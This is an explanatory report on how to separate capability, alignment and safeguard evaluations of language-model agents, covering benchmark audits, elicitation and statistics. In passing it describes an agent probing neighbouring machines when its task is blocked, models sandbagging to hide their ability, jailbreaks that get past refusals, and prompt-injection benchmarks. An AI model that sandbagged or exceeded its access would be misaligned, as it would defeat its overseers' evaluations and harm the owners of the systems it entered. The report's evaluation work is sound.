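# Separating capability evaluations from alignment and safety evaluations in a language-model evaluation programme

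## What capability, alignment and safeguard evaluations ask

Developers test large language models before and after release. An evaluation is an empirical assessment of some property of a model, such as how well it writes code, how often it invents facts or whether it refuses to help with a crime. Organisations use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, what protections to put around it and who should have access to it. These decisions depend on different properties, and a test that measures one property well often measures the others badly.

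Suppose a company sells software teams a coding agent, which is a language model connected to a terminal, a file system and a network. The agent can read a large code base and find flaws that an attacker could exploit. A capability evaluation measures how well it does this. If a customer asks the agent to repair a service and it can't finish without a password, it may report the problem or start probing neighbouring machines for a way in. An alignment evaluation measures how often it does each. A safeguard evaluation tests whether a stranger who opens an account and asks for help breaking into a hospital's network gets anything usable. The result depends on the model's training, the filters around it and the company's rules about who may have an account. An agent could be excellent at finding flaws and never stray from its task, yet still help a stranger who gives a plausible story.

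A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do on a task when it has good tools, good prompts and repeated attempts. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a capability evaluation of a skill that could cause serious harm, such as exploiting software flaws. An alignment evaluation, also called a propensity or behaviour evaluation, measures how often a model behaves as its developer and users intend when it could do otherwise. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and access rules stop misuse of the deployed system without blocking legitimate use.

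### The parts of an evaluation

All of these tests have the same parts. The task is what the model has to do, such as finding a flaw planted in a program. The harness is the software that presents the task, runs the model's commands and records the result. The configuration being tested is the model together with its system prompt, tools, filters, permissions and sampling settings. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, decides what counts as success or misconduct. The score summarizes the grader's verdicts as a number.

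The configuration causes the most confusion, because people use "the model" to mean different things. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (fragments of text) and scores each candidate for the next one. They treat everything else, from the sampling procedure to hidden system prompts and content filters, as background conditions of the test. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and that a feature that stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. The convention is still useful because it distinguishes "the model cannot write this exploit" from "the product will not deliver this exploit", and evidence for the second claim is not evidence for the first.

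### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin find that practitioners consider a model able to do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. They think this conception of ability is too broad. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer a request for the sum of 23 and 34 without doing any addition. Data contamination raises the same problem, since a model that memorised a test's answers during training can score highly without having the skill.

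Under Harding and Sharadin's amendment, a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever it is best explained as directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for short, without claiming that the model has a will or an inner life. Their behavioural test for it is to vary the input and compare the outputs. The output should change when the variation matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when it does not, such as replacing the plus sign with "the sum of". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and counts successes among the rest. If only a few outputs remain, the evaluator should be wary of any claim about ability.

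On this account, a coding agent that declines to write an exploit has not tried and failed, so the refusal should be left out of the calculation. Scoring it as zero is a common mistake that understates what the agent can do. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences, the usual way of teaching a model to refuse, mostly changes how often the model tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. They point out that this training makes very few updates to the model compared with earlier training, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it. Even a perfect content filter only "masks" an ability that the model retains.

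This is why a capability result is a ceiling. The definition asks for *some* set of conditions, so one configuration in which the agent reliably finds the flaws establishes the ability, and fifty badly configured runs do not count against it. If $p(b)$ is the success rate among genuine attempts under conditions $b$, the quantity of interest is

$$C = \max_b \; p(b).$$

No evaluator can try every $b$, so a laboratory measures the highest point it reached, and the true ceiling may be higher. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as giving upper bounds on risk. They achieve this aim only to the extent that the evaluators' elicitation (the work of bringing out a model's full ability) was at least as good as that of anyone who later gets hold of the model. The chapter adds that evaluations of ordinary skills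 often use the level of effort that users will apply in practice. This is sensible for comparing products, but it gives no upper bound on risk.

### Conduct as a rate over situations

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, rather than the most it can do. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress document from early 2024, quotes the evaluation group Apollo Research's definition of a propensity as "the tendency of a system to express one behavior over another", and adds that the comparison concerns actions, leaving motives aside. Both formulations require that the model could have acted in more than one way. If a coding agent has no network access, or is too weak to find a neighbouring machine, the fact that it never probes that machine is no evidence of its propensities. An evaluator must therefore establish that a model had the ability and opportunity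 to misbehave before counting a low rate of misconduct in its favour.

The result is a rate, and a rate needs a population. Let $r_s$ be the frequency of misconduct in situation $s$, and $w_s$ the share of that situation in the test:

$$R = \sum_s w_s \, r_s.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent probes other systems in 20% of runs where its task is blocked and in 0.1% of runs where it is not. If half the tasks in a test set are blocked, the overall rate is about 10%. If blocked tasks make up one run in a hundred, the same agent scores about 0.3%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't interpret either unless the evaluator publishes the mix of tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that current tests of bias, toxicity or flattery often have this problem, because they reduce behaviour to one statistic that is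 sensitive to the variety of situations in the benchmark. Evaluators can address this by reporting $r_s$ for each kind of situation alongside the total.

Tendencies also differ from abilities in that an agent can have too much of them. More skill at a task never makes an agent worse at it, but an agent with too much caution may refuse to open a log file one folder away that it plainly needs, while one with too little may search through other people's servers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues base their measurement model on this point, giving each test item an "ideal band" of a propensity, above and below which success becomes unlikely.

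Safeguards have to work in situations that an adversary chooses. The average failure rate over ordinary traffic matters little if one phrasing in a thousand gets past the safeguards and attackers can share it. The evaluator needs to measure how often attacks requiring a given amount of effort succeed, and also how many legitimate requests the system refuses, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. Both figures describe the whole deployed system, so they are no longer valid once someone changes a filter or an access rule.

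| | Capability evaluation | Alignment evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the most the model can do? | How often does it act as intended when it could do otherwise? | Does the deployed system stop misuse and still serve legitimate users? |
| Configuration tested | The strongest available: good tools, repeated attempts, no refusals in the way | The production configuration, with the permissions the model will have in use | The full production system, filters and access rules included, under attack |
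| Statistic | Best success rate reached among genuine attempts | Rate of misconduct over a stated set of situations, with each kind of situation shown | Share of attacks that succeed at a given effort; share of legitimate requests blocked |
| Error to fear most | Concluding that a skill is absent when the evaluators failed to bring it out | Taking good conduct from situations that offered no real temptation, or that the model recognised as tests | Missing a route that a determined misuser will find |
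| Decision informed | How much protection and security the model needs | How much autonomy and access to give it | Whom to let use it, and on what terms |

### Where the terms come from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations, gave the pairing of ability and tendency in safety work its familiar form. It proposed testing whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities and, under the heading of alignment, whether it has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. The dangerous capabilities it lists include cyber-offence, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and operate copies of itself. The paper combines the two categories in a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model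 as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. They should then demand very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues listed resistance to malicious users among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, alongside power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. A three-way scheme now puts it under safeguards, because a refusal by the model and a block by a filter have the same effect on an attacker, and how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it is a separate question. Their paper partly anticipated this change when it recommended testing models both with and without additions such as output filters.

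The scope has also widened. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, cover 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has providers examine propensities, along with capabilities and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do). The law firm BCLP lists misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and lack of performance reliability among the code's examples of propensities. Lack of performance reliability looks at least as much like a limit of ability,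 so the official lists do not fully separate propensities from capabilities either.

"Safety evaluation" is the most ambiguous of these terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, applies it in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* to both safeguard evaluations and maximal capability evaluations, which testers run before the developer adds guardrails. Grouping them is reasonable because both serve safety, but "the model passed its safety evaluations" could then mean either that the coding agent cannot break into a hospital's computer systems or that it can but something prevents it. This report uses "safety evaluation" only for alignment and safeguard evaluations. It places dangerous-capability evaluations in the capability battery. A battery is a fixed set of tests that address the same question and that an organisation runs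 and reports together.

### Whether ability and tendency can be separated

A sceptic can object that the whole division is artificial. An evaluator never observes an ability or a tendency, only outputs, and outputs change with the prompt. The same prompt that "brings out" a skill might equally be said to "induce" a behaviour. Formal work seems to support the objection. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* grants that one could regard a capability test as a special case of a propensity test, in which the behaviours under comparison are succeeding and failing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues derive something similar. In their model the probability of success on an item is

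$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\theta$ the model's level of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ the edges of the ideal band, $a$ the steepness of those edges and $A$ a scaling factor. Let the upper edge go to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much. The factor containing $b_u$ tends to one, and what remains is the standard curve that psychometricians use for ability.

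Evaluations of ability and conduct can use the same formula, but they support different conclusions and need different evidence. If a coding agent gets into a neighbouring server during a run, that is evidence of ability however leading the prompt was, provided that further runs rule out a fluke. To judge the agent's conduct, the evaluator has to know whether the instructions permitted the intrusion, whether the agent had another way to finish the task, and how many comparable runs passed without incident. A run in which the agent does not get in is evidence about its ability only if it tried to, and counts towards good conduct only if it could have got in and had some reason to.

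An evaluator can arrange those conditions. CeSIA points out that to be truthful a model must both know the truth and report it, so a rising truthfulness score may reflect only wider knowledge. Restricting the test to questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows brings it much closer to measuring honesty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly wrote easy items so that lack of skill would not decide the outcome. They also found that abilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone, which suggests that the two are not the same quantity. However, the gain was uneven. They report it for the habit of answering without knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the supplied text, and they stress that many propensities are irrelevant to many tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous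 tools, likewise reports that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity.

Harding and Sharadin concede to the sceptic that behaviour alone can't settle whether a model was trying, and that evaluators may need to look at its internal computation. A model could easily fool their test by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, because plausible wrong answers can track the input as faithfully as right ones. They also concede that their definition might still ascribe an ability to a model trained so well that no prompt could ever get it to attempt the harmful task, though most people would say the ability had gone. They suggest measuring how much further training it takes to bring the skill back, which could help an evaluator here because a skill that returns after very little training was probably there all along.

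## Working out what an existing test measures

The company with the coding agent probably has a spreadsheet of public benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule) that engineers have added over several years. Some are marked "safety" because their creators called them that, but the label is a poor guide to what a benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Benchmarks that share a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often gave weakly related rankings, and some pairs were negatively related. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two tests resembled each other more if a language model graded both than if both were meant to measure the same thing.

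The team can do most of the sorting by carefully reading each test's items and scoring code, without any new runs. Where scores for many models exist, the team can then check its classifications against them.

### Reading the items

Some faults in a test can be found only by reading its items. The question-answering benchmark bAbI, as Desai and colleagues ran it, instructs the model to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items ask for a two-step route such as "west north". Those items penalised models for following the instruction, and 47 models scored zero on all of them.

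Once the items make sense, the team should imagine two models with the same aims, one of which knows more and reasons better, and ask whether the more capable one would score higher. TruthfulQA has 817 questions built around common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice form, the more capable model will pick more correct answers even if it is no more honest, so the test belongs in the capability battery. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks. Researchers sometimes invert its score so that ignorance counts as safety, which can give the more capable model a lower score. The test still measures ability, so the team should file it as a dangerous-capability evaluation. In a good alignment test, both models can easily do what the situation requires, so the extra ability should make little difference to the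 score.

The team should also ask whether the test requires the model to do the right thing or only to know what it is. ETHICS has a model judge everyday moral scenarios, which a dishonest person could also do well. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in text-based adventure games and records how much harm it does and how much power it seeks. Agent benchmarks divide in the same way. R-Judge has a model read stored records of other agents' runs and label each one safe or unsafe, whereas AgentHarm gives the model tools and a harmful task and records how far it gets. A high R-Judge score might qualify a model to monitor the coding agent, but it is no evidence about how that model would behave in the agent's place. Multiple-choice questions about what a model *would* do fall in between, because the model states a choice but doesn't have to act on it.

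### Trying constant answers

The next check is to work out, without running a model, what score a trivial program would get if it gave the same response to every item, such as a refusal, the word "unsafe", or "cannot be determined". If the program scores well, a model's good score on the test is weak evidence of anything.

HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fails this check by design, since a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The bias benchmark BBQ fails it in part. Half of its questions are ambiguous, such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, and the correct response is always that the answer cannot be determined from the text. A program that always gives this response scores 100% on the ambiguous questions and zero on the "disambiguated" ones, where the text does provide the answer. In the version of TruthfulQA where the model writes its own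 answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark also has a combined score that requires answers to be both truthful and informative.

The clearest case comes from an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). R-Judge's headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Let $\pi$ be the share of records that really are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1, and its verdicts are right a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so its precision is $\pi$. Therefore

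$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \pi \cdot 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

R-Judge's current release has 301 unsafe records out of 571 ($\pi = 0.527$), so labelling every record unsafe gives $F_1 = 0.690$. Of the 21 models that gave usable verdicts, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but beat the constant "unsafe" answer by only 0.012. This is because $F_1$ gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. The problem gets worse as unsafe records become more common, and at $\pi = 0.9$ the constant "unsafe" answer would score 0.947. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives any constant answer exactly 0.5. A team that wants to keep R-Judge can switch to that metric without rerunning anything.

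Incompetence can raise a model's safety score, just as constant refusal can. AgentHarm's main score is the share of each harmful task's grading criteria that the agent meets, so an agent that attempts the task and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that completed three of the audited benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest, had the best AgentHarm safety score, at 0.89. The score alone doesn't show how much of that came from refusals, but AgentHarm's software records them separately, and the team should report them separately too.

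### Comparing a benchmark with general ability

Reading a test to decide what it measures can mislead, because there is a plausible argument for almost any classification. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that uses only scores. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

Their method begins with a table of ordinary capability results. Each of $m$ models gets a row and each of $b$ capability benchmarks a column, which gives a matrix $B$. They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out. They then find the first principal component, the unit vector $v$ for which the weighted sums $Bv$ vary most from model to model. Since models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this direction works as a scale of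 general ability, and each model's capability score is its entry in

$$c = Bv.$$

The twelve benchmarks covered school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, among other subjects. In the main panel of 26 chat models, a single number per model captured 70.8% of the variance in the results.

The last step takes a safety benchmark, orients it so that higher means safer, and computes the Spearman correlation between its scores $s$ and the capability scores $c$. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on one list and its rank on the other, and there are no ties, then

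$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, $-1$ when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treat correlations below 40% as low.

These historical results describe open models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. ETHICS correlated with general ability at 82.2%, the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA at 81.2% and MT-Bench at 78.7%. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn conversations in which a language model grades the answers, and developers have used it to measure alignment with human preferences. All three correlate with general ability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. The correlation was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI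 and −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's own opinion back to them, so more capable models tended to behave worse on both.

Ren and colleagues noticed that the high figure came from a test of moral knowledge and the negative ones from tests of behaviour. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, and their own data justify the warning. When a judge scored TruthfulQA's written answers for truth alone, the correlation with ability was 32.8%. Requiring the answers to be informative as well, so that "no comment" was no longer rewarded, raised the correlation to 72.9%.

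### What a correlation can and cannot establish

A high correlation is a warning that a larger model would probably have scored better anyway. If the coding company's new model beats its old one on ETHICS, the new model is most likely better in general, so the company can't claim to have improved the model's conduct. The property can still matter. Some safety properties may improve with ability, in which case, as Ren and colleagues point out, researchers might do better to work on problems that won't lessen as models grow. Developers with large budgets may also spend more on both ability and good behaviour, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

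Comparing the same model before and after safety training avoids much of the trouble, but Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to this comparison once a score becomes popular. BBQ includes disambiguated questions to contrast with its ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

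Sometimes algebra shows exactly where ability gets in. Researchers often measure calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. If $p_C$ is the model's actual accuracy on answers that it gives with confidence $C$, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_C - C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big].$$

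Only the left-hand part of the Brier score measures calibration. The right-hand part shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so a very accurate model can get a good Brier score even if its calibration is mediocre. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the calibration part alone. Reporting the calibration part avoids this problem.

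A low correlation with general ability proves much less than a high one. Random scores would have no correlation with it either. The correlation can also be low because nearly every model gets full marks, so small accidents decide the ranking, or because unreliable grading leaves the scores hardly related to anything. PropensityBench reports a low correlation for its test of dangerous tendencies. This answers the objection that the test mainly measures general ability, but it does not establish what the test does measure.

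When sorting tests, the size of a correlation with ability matters more than its sign. Negative correlations therefore need more care than Ren and colleagues give them when they call the MACHIAVELLI figure low. WMDP, with its score inverted, has a correlation of −88.6% with ability, which is stronger than the 82.2% for ETHICS. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test are harder to interpret, because more capable models may have worse tendencies or may just be better at playing the game and working out what the user thinks. A team can't tell which without checking whether the weaker models were able to misbehave.

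The same benchmark can also measure mainly refusal in one set of models and mainly ability in another. Scores on HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) had a correlation with ability of −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models, which have had no chat training. Base models are unlikely to refuse, so their harmless answers probably come mostly from inability.

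Desai and colleagues provide the larger and more recent check. They found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others under their own label. The pattern held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They also offer a relabelling test, which a team can apply to a single suspicious benchmark:

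$$T = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed label}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current label}}.$$

Each term is the benchmark's average correlation, ignoring sign, with the other benchmarks under that label. A positive $T$ favours the new label. For BBQ accuracy, moving from "bias" to "reasoning" gave $T = 0.15$, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, fitted its own label better than any of three capability labels, with $T$ between −0.62 and −0.52. If the benchmarks under the current label have little in common, almost any coherent group will appear to fit better. The test also doesn't adjust for the general ability that affects scores on most benchmarks. The team should therefore check the items whenever $T$ is positive. BBQ's items support the "reasoning" label, since a model can get them wrong through poor reasoning as well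 as prejudice.

### How many models a comparison needs

All of these correlations treat each model as one observation, and few evaluators have many models. The audit by Wang and colleagues illustrates this problem. They ran R-Judge, AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo with the official code on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with results on the other three benchmarks.

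Across the 18 models in the audit, skill at recognising harmless records on R-Judge was almost uncorrelated with performance on AgentHarm (+0.02). With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off and might have suggested that training a model to refuse makes it suspicious of everything. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

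That is about what chance predicts. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of Spearman's $\rho$ over $n$ models is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

or 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.20 for 26. Even in the 2024 study, then, a correlation of 40% was only about two standard deviations from zero. Figures near 80% are safe from this objection, but the ordering of the weaker ones is not. The effective number of models is smaller still when many come from one developer. Eight of the 26 chat models in that study were sizes of Qwen 1.5. In the audit, leaving out one developer at a time moved the +0.02 anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

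Adding models weakened another result. Across 21 models, general knowledge (an average of MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA) correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, which suggested that more capable models behaved worse. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40. The 95% interval for the change between the original and enlarged panels (−0.25 to +0.78) includes zero, so the audit can't show that the relationship changed. It also can't show that the relationship existed in the first place.

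The researchers acknowledge other limits. They ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and reasoning without tools, so results "adjusted for capability" are not adjusted for skill with tools. The firmest findings are the result for the constant answer, which is arithmetic, and the benchmarks' different rankings of the same 18 models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, had already found no sign of agreement among four agent benchmarks on twelve models (Kendall's $W$ = 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is full agreement). The benchmarks cover different risks, so neither result discredits any of them, but both count against quoting any one as *the* safety score of an agent.

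A company with only five models of its own should not calculate correlations from them. It can instead run a new benchmark on some of the 53 models whose results Desai and colleagues have published. It can then report an uncertainty interval that accounts for the similarity of models from the same family, and check whether the result holds when each developer's models are removed in turn. If the company can't afford this, a careful reading of the test items is better evidence than a correlation over seven models.

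### A worked sorting

The table applies these checks to nine benchmarks that often appear on inherited lists.

| Benchmark | Battery | Reason | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Capability | The grade depends on the quality of the answers, which improves with ability | Use it to compare products, and draw no conclusions about conduct |
| ETHICS | Capability | It tests recognition of accepted moral judgements | Use it to confirm that a model knows a norm before testing whether it follows it |
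| TruthfulQA, multiple-choice | Capability | A better-informed model wins without being more honest | Relabel it as knowledge of common misconceptions |
| WMDP | Capability (dangerous) | It tests hazardous knowledge | Report plain accuracy, and keep refusals out of the calculation |
| BBQ | Split | Ambiguous items can reveal prejudice; disambiguated items test comprehension | Put the ambiguous items in the alignment battery and keep the others as a control |
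| MACHIAVELLI | Alignment | It records what the model does when harmful moves are open to it | Check that good scores do not come from poor play |
| HarmBench | Safeguard | Someone is asking for harmful help, and the score is the share of attempts that fail | Run it on the full production system, paired with a test of over-refusal such as OR-Bench |
| AgentHarm | Safeguard, after rescoring | The user is malicious, but the score mixes refusal with failure | Count refusals, failed attempts and completed tasks separately |
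| R-Judge | None of the three | The model judges other agents' conduct | Use it to choose graders and monitors, with balanced accuracy as the metric |

Some of these placements are debatable. AgentHarm could go under alignment, since it records what an agent chooses to do, but a hostile user sets the task, which favours the safeguard battery. Some statistical evidence also supports this placement. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, though the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. InjecAgent and AgentDojo belong in the same battery because an attacker chooses what the agent reads.

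How to handle a benchmark that fits no battery depends on why it doesn't fit. If a test contains two kinds of item, as BBQ does, the team can split it and report two scores. If the items are sound but the score combines two outcomes, the team can rescore the stored runs. A test of judging, such as R-Judge, is useful for validating the programme's own graders. Li and colleagues keep it separate from the 40 benchmarks in their survey that test how agents behave.

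Some of the remaining tests will no longer distinguish between models. Desai and colleagues set aside any benchmark on which the best and median models differed by less than 5% of the possible score range, which excluded four of their 56. A team can apply the same cutoff and stop using such tests to compare models. It may still want to run them occasionally, because a sudden fall in a score that has been near its maximum for years can reveal a fault in a new version of the model or in the test software.

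## Building the capability battery

Once the company has sorted its tests, it can run the capability battery to find the most its coding agent can do. The team must choose which version of the model to test, which tools to give it, how long to let it work, how many attempts to allow and whether to train it further on the task. Together, these choices are called elicitation. Any weak choice lowers the score, and a reader can't detect this from the score alone.

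The team doesn't need its best effort for every test. If the agent breaks into the test network with a plain setup, it has the ability, and further work wouldn't change any decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at the "Critical" level of cyber ability because it can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". One successful setup is enough to support such a finding. The team should spend most of its budget on skills the agent seems to lack, where the result depends on how hard the team tried.

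### Which version of the model to test

Suppose the released agent refuses 40% of the tasks in a hacking test and solves half of the rest. Its score is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30.$$

If the refused tasks are no harder than the others, the agent's ability is nearer 50%. But the tasks that provoke refusals could also be the hardest. Without an assumption about their difficulty, the team knows only that the agent's ability lies between 30%, if it would have failed every task it refused, and 70%, if it would have solved them all.

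Testing a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained or configured not to refuse, removes most of this guesswork. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of the ability required, while the fully trained model refused.

The developer has to produce and guard a version that refuses no requests, and outside evaluators can test it only if the developer gives them access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against explicit refusals may produce a model that complies but covertly underperforms. The team should therefore check a sample of failed runs for signs of underperformance. The production version is good enough for testing ordinary skills, provided that it refuses almost none of the tasks.

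### Tools and harness

A harness determines what a model can remember and do between steps, which can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores for the same model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra's best score with that harness was 99.9%.

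| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

OpenAI had found the likely reason in late July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%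 to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher numbers, and ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it tests every developer's model through the same interface. To estimate a model's capability ceiling, the team should use the higher score, because someone misusing the model would also choose the better harness. Comparing models across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

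For the coding agent, a serious harness would include a debugger, a network scanner, a place to run code and a way to keep notes over a long job. Building it may take engineers weeks. A generic harness is enough to check whether this month's version is better than last month's, as long as the team uses the same one for both.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

The simplest way to set a token or time budget is to keep raising it until the score stops improving. Astra's Provider Adapter scores hardly change with reasoning effort, so more effort would probably add little. Its Standard scores are still rising at the highest setting, so 62.7% may not be the most it can score on that harness. The team should also try several settings, because scores don't always rise steadily with effort. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and the run with none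 was the most expensive of all.

The report should state the token budget, because a model that fails after a million tokens might have succeeded with two million. Within a week of publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one section by replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget".

Repeated attempts can matter even more. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

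$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability $p = 0.05$, its probability of succeeding at least once in $k = 20$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$. An agent that looks nearly useless on a single try will therefore probably succeed for an attacker who can run it 20 times.

The team shouldn't apply the formula to an average over different tasks. An average of 5% could mean that the agent solves every task one time in twenty, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. In the second case, its score after twenty attempts is still 5%. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two. Published scores need the same care. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes on his blog that Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts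 independent, a success rate of only 70% per attempt would produce that result.

Small samples make rare successes easy to miss. If the agent fails a task in all 50 runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, it would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. Zero successes in 50 runs is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't do the task. The choice of bound for a release rule is part of setting the threshold.

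The number of attempts per task should reflect how many a misuser could make, since twenty attempts cost roughly twenty times as much to run as one. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own machine can keep trying and sees at once when an exploit works, while an attacker on a live hospital network may get only a few tries before the defenders notice. A single attempt is often enough for comparing products, since most customers use the first answer.

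### Further training on the task

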